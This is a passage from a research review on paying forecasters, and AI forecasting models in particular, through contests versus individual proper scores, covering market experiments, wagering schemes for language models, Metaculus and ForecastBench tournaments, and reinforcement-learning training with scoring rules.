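Contestants in the parimutuel consensus mechanism state probabilities, unlike racetrack bettors. In Freeman and Pennock's simulations with football forecasts, described earlier, contestants in large groups could rarely gain by reporting false probabilities, but about 10% of contestants in groups of ten could.

The distortions were small. In the full groups with the most unequal stakes, the best misreport differed from the contestant's belief by an average of 0.04. A profitable misreport can't move the price by more than that difference, so even successful manipulation would do little damage to the pooled forecast. With moderately unequal stakes, fewer than one contestant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting. Those who could had about six times the average stake, and gained around half a percent of it.

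In small groups, the distribution of money made surprisingly little difference to how many contestants could gain from manipulation. Freeman and Pennock suggest that large bettors can move the price more but also make it harder for small bettors to do so. Inequality did affect how much a manipulator could earn. As groups grew, the average gain fell quickly with equal stakes but rose with very unequal ones.

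The simulations treat the original forecasts as honest, but the contest awarded Brier points towards a season-long scoreboard, which gave people who cared about their rank a reason to exaggerate. The simulations also have only one contestant misreport at a time, so they don't cover collusion or a contest in which every model has learned to misreport.

### Markets against scored polls

The closest field comparison of betting with individual scoring comes from the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical forecasting. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports on two seasons of it, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. The project randomly assigned participants to a market or a "prediction poll". Market participants traded with one another in a double auction and competed for the highest earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed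 for the best Brier score.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and adjusted the result for past miscalibration. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared team polls with a different kind of market in a later season with 136 questions. Traders bought and sold contracts through an automated market maker, software that always quotes a price and moves it after each purchase. Ordinary forecasters and elite "superforecasters" had separate markets and polls. The table shows the average Brier penalty, where lower is better. The scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used elsewhere in this report for yes-or-no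 events.

| Forecast | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Simple average of team polls | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, weighted and adjusted | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The difference between the markets and the adjusted polls was not statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues call it a virtual tie, but the estimate is imprecise. The polls' overall advantage was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.010, so the data are compatible with anything from a very slight lead for markets to a lead of about 0.035 for polls. Elite forecasters improved accuracy by 0.045, even though their groups were less than a third as large.

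#### How much came from combining the forecasts

The two lower rows of the table use forecasts from the same people, so they differ only in how the researchers combined the forecasts. With ordinary forecasters, changing the method turned a small deficit against the market into a small lead. The researchers gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times as much weight as the median one. They also used only the most recent 20% of ordinary forecasters' forecasts, whereas the simple average included old ones that people had not updated.

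They then made the average more extreme by raising its odds to a power. For the elite polls, the power was 1.32, which turns a forecast of 0.70 into about 0.75. Market prices weren't adjusted this way at first. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the elite market, its penalty fell from 0.173 to 0.161, closing about 70% of its gap with the elite polls. A power of 1.32 had also worked best in a test on the previous season's market prices, so this improvement didn't depend on hindsight.

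The unadjusted prices were too close to 0.5, as with the favourite-longshot bias. The elite market had the largest calibration error of the four groups, at 0.021 compared with 0.009 for the elite polls. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, those errors would mean typical gaps of about 10 and 7 percentage points between forecast and frequency. But the polls had been adjusted using past data and the prices hadn't, so the difference isn't evidence that trading makes people less calibrated.

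The market maker's settings may have contributed. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money. Buying 100 contracts raised a price from $50 to about $60 and cost about $5,500. Even a trader who was certain that an event would happen, and spent the whole starting balance on it, could raise its price only from $50 to about $66. Atanasov and colleagues note that a different setting would have let each trade move the price further, although they couldn't replay the season to see the effect.

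#### Incentives, information and talent

Neither study compares competition with pure solo scoring. In the later season, participants in both systems received a $250 gift certificate for making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy, and returning participants received another $100. The only rewards for accuracy were a place on a leaderboard and a chance at elite status. Poll members therefore had the same reason as traders to care about beating their rivals, and perhaps to exaggerate their probabilities.

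Even the poll scores depended partly on how rivals did. If a forecaster skipped a question, the project filled in the average score of the active forecasters in the same group. A forecaster who wanted a high rank did best to answer only the questions where they expected to beat that average. The market maker rewards a trader for improving on the previous price, as the market scoring rule did in Healy and colleagues' experiment. So the "individual" polls and the "competitive" market each had some features of both individual scoring and a contest.

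The forecasters also had different information. Traders worked alone but could see the price, which reflected other traders' views. Team members could discuss the questions and saw a team score as well as their own. If the teams forecast better than isolated individuals would have, discussion might be the reason. The teams and the market could then have tied even if one system had better incentives, because the other's exchange of information could have helped by the same amount.

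Ordinary forecasters were randomly assigned, so their results give a fairly trustworthy comparison of the whole systems. The comparison of elite forecasters is weaker because the people in each system may have differed in skill or effort. Of the 107 returning elite forecasters, 85 chose the polls and 22 chose the market, and most of the newly promoted ones stayed in the kind of system where they had earned promotion.

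A separate experiment shows how much a market's rules can matter. In the season before the main comparison, the project randomly assigned forecasters to a double auction or a market with an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the penalties were 0.245 for the auction and 0.211 for the market maker. The difference is significant and larger than the estimated gap between markets and polls. The different rules probably explain why the polls beat the market in Atanasov's 2017 study but only tied with it in the later one.

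The auction tended to do worst when a question had fewer than 100 traders or had only recently opened. In an auction, someone with relevant information can't trade unless another person takes the other side, but an automated market maker always will. A market of two or three AI models would have far fewer traders than any of these, so an organiser who wants them to trade has a good reason to supply the other side of each bet.

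The scored polls ranked most forecasters more consistently than the markets did. For ordinary forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, the correlation between their ranks in the two seasons was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. One large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the season, while a single question has a limited effect on an average Brier score. The difference disappeared among elite forecasters. Those who had qualified through a market did about as well in the following season's polls as those who had qualified through a poll, although only 21 had qualified through a market.

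## Contests between language models

So far, nobody seems to have paid the same language models both ways, by contest and by solo score, for forecasts of the same events. Researchers have instead tested whether stakes can show which model to trust, and whether talk of betting changes a model's answers. Developers also enter models in live tournaments, whose rules give them reasons to be honest or to exaggerate. (Worked figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

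### Stakes that show how large an advantage a model expects

In the older weighted-score mechanism, a contestant that expects to beat the pool should stake as much as it can, and one that expects to lose should stake nothing. The stakes therefore show who expects to win but not by how much. Luo and colleagues designed a family of contests, called WALLA, in which the size of the stake is informative. A model with stake *m* and proper score *s* receives

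*m* × (*s* − *b* − *c* × *m*),

where *b* is a baseline calculated only from the rivals' forecasts and stakes, and *c* is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The last term charges the model *c* × *m*², so doubling the stake quadruples the charge.

The baseline depends only on the rivals, so a model with any positive stake does best by reporting honestly, as under the competitive rule. Unlike in the weighted-score mechanism, the rivals' stakes don't affect the weight on a model's own score, so this guarantee doesn't require immutable beliefs. A model that stakes nothing receives nothing whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest, but its forecast also gets no weight.

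If a model predicts that its score will exceed the baseline by *a* on average, and it stakes *m*, its expected payment is *a* × *m* − *c* × *m*². The stake that maximizes this payment is *a*/(2*c*), or zero if *a* is negative. Luo and colleagues set *c* to one half in their experiments, so the best stake is *a* when *a* is positive.

Suppose model A gives an event a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.5. A estimates that its Brier reward will exceed B's by 0.16, so it stakes 0.16. If B treats A's forecast as mistaken, it also estimates an advantage of 0.16 and stakes the same amount. The stake-weighted average is then 0.70, the same as the plain average. But if B's estimate accounts for its own lack of data and for A's data being right 90% of the time, B predicts a lower reward for itself than for A. It then stakes as little as it can, and the combined forecast moves close to 0.9. Weighting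 by stakes therefore improves on a plain average only if the models can estimate, at least roughly, which one is better informed.

#### Two baselines and a limited loss

The first version of the scheme, WALLA I, uses the rivals' average score as the baseline, weighted by their stakes. WALLA II averages the rivals' forecasts, then scores the result. WALLA I allows the same kind of riskless profit as the weighted-score mechanism. If two rivals report 0.9 and 0.5 with equal stakes, a third model with a small stake can gain by reporting 0.7, whatever the outcome. Under WALLA II, the baseline is the score of a 0.7 forecast, so this profit disappears.

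WALLA II has a different flaw. If the third model believes the probability is 0.7, it should expect to lose when a rival changes its forecast to 0.7, because by the third model's own estimate that rival has improved. But if the rival at 0.9 makes that change, the rivals' average falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the third model expects to gain. Luo and colleagues prove that each version has one of these flaws and avoids the other.

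Neither version balances the budget. With the Brier reward and *c* at one half, the organiser can lose up to 0.5 per question, regardless of how many models take part or how much they stake. For example, a model receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it stakes 1 and forecasts perfectly against a completely wrong rival with almost no stake. A larger *c* lowers the maximum loss. It also shrinks every model's best stake in the same proportion, so in theory the weights on the forecasts don't change.

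### Accuracy and calibration in the wagering experiments

Luo and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They kept each model's parameters fixed and attached a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and sets a stake. After each question, the stake that would have been best can be calculated from the network's own payment, without the rivals' forecasts, and training moves the network's future stakes towards it.

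In one experiment, four copies of Aloe answered biomedical research questions from PubMedQA. One copy, chosen at random for each question, also received the abstract of a relevant paper. In the other experiments, the four different models answered questions from two general exams (MMLU and ARC-Challenge), a medical exam (MedMCQA) and PubMedQA. The table compares plain averaging, WALLA I and a central combiner, a network that takes the internal states of all the models as input. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the ECE in percentage points.

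| Questions | Plain average | WALLA I | WALLA I, logarithmic pooling | Central combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies | 71.7%, 2.27 | 87.0%, 9.76 | Not in the comparison | 87.8%, 7.53 |
| PubMedQA, four models | 76.5%, 11.51 | 82.1%, 11.58 | 81.6%, 7.51 | 84.8%, 7.55 |
| MedMCQA | 76.5%, 8.10 | 81.2%, 7.59 | 80.3%, 2.07 | 82.7%, 2.21 |
| MMLU | 85.2%, 5.10 | 86.8%, 3.34 | 87.4%, 2.88 | 87.1%, 1.99 |
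| ARC-Challenge | 87.4%, 7.40 | 89.9%, 6.24 | 90.7%, 2.96 | 90.4%, 2.19 |

With four copies of Aloe, the stakes raised accuracy by 15 points but more than quadrupled the calibration error. The network had learned to stake almost nothing when its copy had no abstract, so the combined forecast was close to the informed copy's, with much the same accuracy and miscalibration. The informed copy was right 87.6% of the time and had an ECE of 7.38. The plain average is better calibrated but much less useful, because the three copies without the abstract outweigh the one with it.

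With four different models, the gains were smaller. On MMLU, WALLA I was slightly less accurate than Gemma 2 alone, which scored 87.2%. Weighting each model by how confident its answer looked was almost as accurate as WALLA I, at 86.6%, and had an ECE of only 1.36. But confidence weighting did worse on MedMCQA, with an accuracy of 74.4%, and it rewards models with more influence if they exaggerate their confidence.

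Calibration depended a good deal on how the forecasts were combined. WALLA I normally uses an ordinary weighted average. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it so that the probabilities sum to one. With equal weights, it combines forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.75, while the ordinary average gives 0.70. Switching to logarithmic pooling lowered the ECE in all four experiments with different models, from 7.59 to 2.07 on MedMCQA, and changed accuracy by about a point or less. Logarithmic pooling usually gives more extreme forecasts, so the ordinary average was probably too cautious. An organiser can make this switch without changing anyone's payment.

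#### A forecasting test where knowing more means being less sure

The more confident model can also be the wrong one to trust. In BayesX, a synthetic forecasting test built by Luo and colleagues, a model without evidence tends to favour one outcome strongly, but the evidence often shows that the outcomes are more evenly balanced. Again, only one copy of a model received the evidence. The researchers measured how much probability would have to be moved for the combined forecast to be correct.

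With four copies, this error was 33 percentage points for the plain average, 44 for confidence weighting and 9 for WALLA I. The informed copy always staked the most, even though its forecast looked the least certain. With twelve copies, it still staked the most, but WALLA I's error rose to 24 points, presumably because the small stakes of the eleven uninformed copies added up. The central combiner's error was only 8 points.

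#### What the payments rewarded

These experiments test how to weight forecasts, since the payments never changed the forecasts. Luo and colleagues also didn't train a second set of stakes on solo scores, so their results don't show whether models forecast more honestly or accurately when they compete.

An overconfident model overestimates its score and stakes too much. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to events that happen 90% of the time, and its rival assigns 0.5. By its own probabilities, the model has an advantage of 0.24, so it stakes that amount, but its real advantage is only 0.15. When Luo and colleagues calibrated Gemma 2 with temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model's probabilities more or less extreme, its average loss on MedMCQA halved. On MMLU, the improvement was well within the margin of error. The contest would therefore have rewarded a developer for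 calibrating Gemma 2 on at least one set of questions, as solo scoring normally would too.

When all four models were calibrated, the accuracy of the combined forecast on MedMCQA rose from 81.2% to 82.5%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 7.59 to 10.56. Both also rose on MMLU, while on ARC-Challenge ECE rose and accuracy fell slightly. Averaging can make calibrated forecasts too cautious, so an organiser may need to calibrate the combined forecast separately.

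### Betting in a prompt

Luo and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal state, which most users of commercial models don't have. The researchers suggest that such models might learn to estimate their own advantage from their prompts. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tried a simpler form of betting that uses only a prompt.

Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Three other models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that had answered it, but not its name. In the control condition, the prompt told them to be accurate. In the betting condition, they started with a million units of an imaginary currency, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, and had to finish with as much as possible. After each of four rounds, they learned which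 answers had been right, and the betting models also saw their new balance. Each of the three models went through the experiment three times per condition, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition.

The betting models were right 81.5% of the time and the control models 79.1%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089). The betting models improved faster, gaining 12.0 points from the first round to the last, compared with 2.9 for the controls (p = 0.011). Part of their larger gain came from starting about four points behind, but they finished about five points ahead.

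Neither condition did very well overall. Four of the six models answered correctly at least 90% of the time, and the other two did so 22% and 38% of the time. Someone who always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, and the betting models reached that level only in the last round. Much of what the betting models learned may therefore have been which models were weak.

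The stakes were more informative. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 were right 74% of the time, while the 170 predictions with stakes of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time. Balances and accuracy both grew from round to round, so predictions with larger stakes would have been right more often even if the models had staked at random within each round. But this can't explain the 99%, because average accuracy was only 87% even in the last round.

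The stakes, which Todasco describes as a calibrated confidence signal, separate likely from unlikely predictions. But a stake of 20,000 isn't a probability, so nobody can check whether it matches a frequency. The control models gave only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether betting is more informative than asking for a probability.

The payment rule doesn't explain why stakes rose so smoothly with confidence. Each round had 150 bets at even odds. To maximize its expected balance, a model would have had to stake 100,000 on each of its ten most confident predictions in the first round, and almost nothing on the rest. The models spread their money more widely, as a cautious human bettor might.

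No model's payment depended on what another model did, so the experiment compares a solo bet with a request to be accurate and doesn't test competition. The betting prompt also changed the goal, the form of the answer and the feedback at once, so any of the three could have caused the faster improvement.

### Betting on the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on the tournament's 104 matches. About a day before each match, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money on one result at bookmakers' odds. The probabilities implied by those odds served as a fifth forecaster.

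The Brier penalty in the table runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who gave each result a one-in-three chance would average 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier penalty | ECE | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.116 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 0.111 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.068 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 0.097 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
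| Betting market | 0.469 | Not given | None | None |

All four models were underconfident. The results they thought most likely happened more often than they predicted. Ding and colleagues partly attribute this to the tournament having few upsets. With only 104 matches, luck also has a large effect on the ECE. If the forecasts fell evenly into five or six of the ten bins used to calculate it, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of 0.08 or 0.09. The differences between the models' ECEs are therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

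The betting results are an even weaker measure of calibration. Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier penalties, but Claude lost 18% of what it staked and Grok gained 10%. The four models chose the same likeliest result in 92% of matches, so the difference came mainly from how they bet. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, compared with 5% for Grok. Someone who staked $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models.

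Claude also tended to stake more when it was less confident, unlike the models in Todasco's experiment. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the best bet at a bookmaker is the one whose odds most understate its chance of winning, and that may be a long shot. Stakes are a guide to confidence only if every bet has the same odds, such as even odds, because then the surest prediction is also the best bet.

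Here too, the models didn't bet against one another, and no group of models forecast the matches without betting. Their forecasts also weren't independent of the market. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast.

### Trading for profit

*Prediction Arena* (2026) lets models trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets. It ranks them by account value, on the theory that a model can profit only by finding events the market has mispriced. It describes profit as "calibration against the crowd".

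A well-calibrated model can rank low on this measure because it bets badly. The World Cup results show this problem, and *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) demonstrates it more directly. In a replay of past markets, the researchers kept the forecaster the same and changed only how the system chose bets, sized them and limited its risk. These changes materially affected the results, although the sample was small.

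Other designs reduce the role of trading skill. In the market of Begin and colleagues, the models stated only their answers and confidence. A fixed formula then set the bets, staking a larger share of a model's wealth the more its confidence exceeded the price. Wealth carried over between questions, so models with good records gained influence. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), the models don't trade, and the organisers compare each forecast with the Polymarket price at the deadline. This is close to solo scoring, because the benchmark doesn't depend on the other models in the contest.

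A comparison with market prices also depends on when the model makes its forecast. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi events at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. With web search, four of the ten had a lower Brier penalty than the market just after it opened, but none did just before it closed. Seven did better than the market when its price was between 0.4 and 0.6, and all ten did much worse when the price was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Changing the deadline could therefore change which models win and lose in a contest that rewards them for beating the price.

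### Metaculus' tournaments for bots

Metaculus runs the clearest example of a contest in which AI forecasters compete for a shared prize. Its main tournament runs three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions and a prize pool of $50,000 (Metaculus, 2026). A smaller one, MiniBench, offers $1,000 for about 60 questions every two weeks. The entry rules forbid human involvement in the forecasts and allow each user only one bot that can win a prize, which limits the advantage of entering copies of the same bot.

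The tournament uses the Peer score, which is the competitive scoring rule applied to log scores and multiplied by 100. The bots' total scores determine their ranks. Each bot's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total, as Metaculus explains, but a bot with a negative total gets nothing.

If payments were proportional to points, with losses as well as gains, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Metaculus squares each forecaster's total instead, for reasons Sylvain gives in *New Tournament Scoring*. When prizes were proportional to points, everyone got a very small share. Recalculating the prizes of past tournaments with squared totals gave the best forecaster an average of 21% of the money and the top ten 73%. Squaring also encourages bots to take part throughout, because a bot that joins halfway and earns half as many points gets only a quarter as much money.

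#### How much squaring encourages exaggeration

Squaring rewards risk, because a gain of 100 points raises the square by more than a loss of 100 points lowers it. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions, and a calculation supports this for the leading bots. Suppose a bot believes that an event has a probability of 0.9 and all its rivals report 0.5. If *S* is the bot's total on the other questions, its best report has odds of

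9 × (*S* + points if the event happens) / (*S* + points if it does not).

A bot with 5,000 points should report 0.904, which is almost honest. A bot with 500 points should report about 0.95, although exaggerating this much raises its expected prize by less than half a percent. Both figures assume that the bot's report doesn't noticeably affect the total of all the squares. In the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest totals ranged from about 3,700 to 5,400, so the winners had little reason to exaggerate. The rule is less suitable for weak bots, since a bot that expects a negative total can win money only by luck.

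A tournament with hundreds of questions is therefore much safer than a proportional prize for a single event, though this depends on the questions being independent. Metaculus helps by giving less weight to questions that are likely to resolve together.

Some bot developers found a way to raise their scores without improving their forecasts. On questions about whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, Metaculus at first accepted forecasts spread over a continuous range. Some bots put all their probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which human forecasters couldn't easily do by hand. Metaculus then changed the format of these questions. The trick exploited how the log score treated the range, so it would have worked under solo scoring too.

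#### Results from spring 2026

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions from the tournament held between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters provided a benchmark on 99 of the questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten leading bots, chosen for their results on the other questions, and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecasts.

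The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. On a yes-or-no question, that deficit means the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the deficit was 20 points, or about 18% less probability. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

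These scores combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better calibration. They also don't show that the prize caused the improvement, because the underlying models improved over the same period. In a survey, developers recommended methods to avoid overconfidence but disagreed about whether to adjust a bot's probabilities after it makes a forecast.

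The models inside the bots may not be told that they are in a contest. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which can't win prizes and all use the same basic prompt. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and doesn't mention rivals or money. The best of these bots came 18th, but this isn't clear evidence that prizes help, because the outside developers also used more elaborate systems for research and for combining forecasts. The prize may have motivated them to build these systems, in which case the contest influenced the developers rather than the models.

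### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores each system separately, with no shared prize. Epoch AI describes its metric as a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, which runs from 0% to 100% and gives an uninformed guess 50%. The adjustment lets the organisers compare systems that answered different questions. Metaculus handles the same problem by subtracting rivals' scores, but ForecastBench shows that an organiser can correct for difficulty without making anyone's payment depend on a rival's forecast.

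The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the median superforecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

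The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is an extrapolation rather than a direct contest. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

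ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price with each market question, so the calibration it measures on those questions may partly be the market's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that by 11 August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten those prices, after correcting for the number of tests, and that 442 had done worse. A system that copied the price would have outscored most of the others and matched the market's calibration. A contest that rewarded only beating the price would give a copier nothing, but it would also encourage the other systems to depart from the price when they had no better information. Metaculus instead hides the crowd's forecast from contestants at the start of many tournament questions, and it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

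Researchers could use ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournament to compare the two kinds of payment. A bot called "cassi", presumably from the developer of ForecastBench's leading system, came sixth in the spring tournament. Its results can't show whether the prize changed its forecasts, because the two sets of questions were different and the developer may have entered different versions. But ForecastBench already takes some questions from Metaculus. If developers entered one system for the same questions under both rules, with the same information, researchers could check whether its probabilities were more extreme when it was competing for a share of the money.

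## What contests add when forecasting models are trained

Developers already train language models to forecast, and they nearly always reward each forecast for its own accuracy. The mathematics of training predicts much of what a contest would change, and for one kind of contest it predicts no change at all. (Derivations and worked figures without a named source are again original.)

### Learning from questions with known outcomes

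A model's training data end at some date and contain nothing about later events. Developers can therefore collect questions about those events once the outcomes are known, show the model only earlier evidence, and score its forecasts immediately. Most developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

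In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, along with news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was the negative of the forecast's squared error. In later runs they added 100,000 machine-written questions. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes would have let it memorise the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

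On 1,265 later questions, training lowered the model's Brier penalty from 0.215 to 0.190 and its ECE from 0.089 to 0.062, with seven answers combined into each forecast. OpenAI's much larger o1 model had a penalty of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093. Polymarket's prices still scored much better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

Newer systems also learn to find their own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 events, with forecasts on several dates for most of them. On later questions, its Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. When they gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. They also gave several models the articles found by the original version and those found by the trained version. Each model's penalty was 0.011 to 0.016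 lower with the trained version's articles. Solo scoring therefore taught the model to research better as well as to state better probabilities, though people often hope a contest will produce that extra research effort.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also used the Brier score as the reward for a model that searches for information. The model roughly tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, at about 5% of the running cost. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training with the same reward on live questions for eight consecutive days, during which accuracy generally improved.

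#### When the model also has to choose the answer

Many questions can't be answered with a single probability, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine. The model then has to give an answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

(1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong) − (squared error of the stated confidence).

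If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². A model therefore earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. On questions that require facts from several passages, training with this reward gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. On maths problems, the ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26.

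Damani and colleagues show that the log score can't simply replace the squared error here. If a model gives an answer that is 50% likely to be right and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 from the log score, or −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, found a different problem with the squared-error reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions that software had written from news articles. Under the same reward Damani and colleagues used, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so the model had little to gain from looking for one. Without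 giving the model a rival, Chandak and colleagues got it to try harder questions by adding a second point for a right answer. This raised the average reward for such a guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

#### Learning from chance outcomes

A single outcome gives a noisy training signal. A one-in-six chance is the right forecast for a die landing on six, but whatever happens, a more extreme forecast would have scored better. Levy (2025) measured this effect in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In another, software drew a yes or no at random, with the right answer as the percentage chance of a yes, and scored the model against the draw.

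After 512 problems, the model trained on random draws got about 65% of the answers right, compared with 75% for the one trained on the true numbers. A model rewarded only for using the right format got about 68%, so training on random draws was worse than rewarding format alone.

When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they settled on 50% for every question. Levy then used Polymarket prices as targets instead. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Training on prices reduces the noise in the targets, but it also teaches a model the market's errors, and the test measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy.

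### Proper scores that train different models

All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast, but training with different ones can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 yes-or-no news questions, changing only the scoring rule between runs. Two of the rules came from the "beta" family, which lets a developer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5. The table shows the results on 965 other questions. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

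| Training reward | Brier penalty | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No forecasting training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 965 questions, and most of the comparison used a single training run per reward, although Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds. But Beta(8,8) left the model much less calibrated than the other rewards did. A contest could therefore produce better or worse calibration than a particular solo score just because its formula has a different shape, so a fair test would compare the contest with several solo scores.

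### A rival's score as a baseline

Suppose a developer trains a model with the competitive rule, which subtracts a rival's score from the model's own. Let π(*x*) be the probability that the model writes the forecast *x*, and let *y* be the outcome. Training estimates the direction in which to change the parameters by averaging

*S*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*x*)

over the model's answers. The second factor, the gradient, is the change in the parameters that makes the answer *x* more likely, and the score determines how strongly to apply it.

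If a rival forecasts *z*, the competitive rule adds the term

−*S*(*z*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*x*).

When the model's answer affects neither *z* nor *y*, the average of this term is the rival's average score times the average of ∇ log π(*x*). The second average is always zero:

Σ π(*x*) ∇ log π(*x*) = Σ ∇π(*x*) = ∇ Σ π(*x*) = ∇1 = 0.

Making one answer more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount, so the changes cancel. The rival's score therefore does not change the expected training gradient.

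Subtracting a number from the reward can still reduce the noise. Without subtraction, every answer with a positive reward becomes more likely, and good answers gain on bad ones only on average over many samples. In the next table, the event's true probability is 0.9 and the model answers 0.9. The last column is the root mean square of the adjusted Brier reward, and a smaller figure generally means less noise.

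| What training subtracts | If the event happens | If it does not | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| The reward of a rival at 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.56 | 0.29 |
| The reward of a rival at 0.8 | +0.03 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| The reward of the model's own second answer, at 0.88 | +0.004 | −0.036 | 0.01 |

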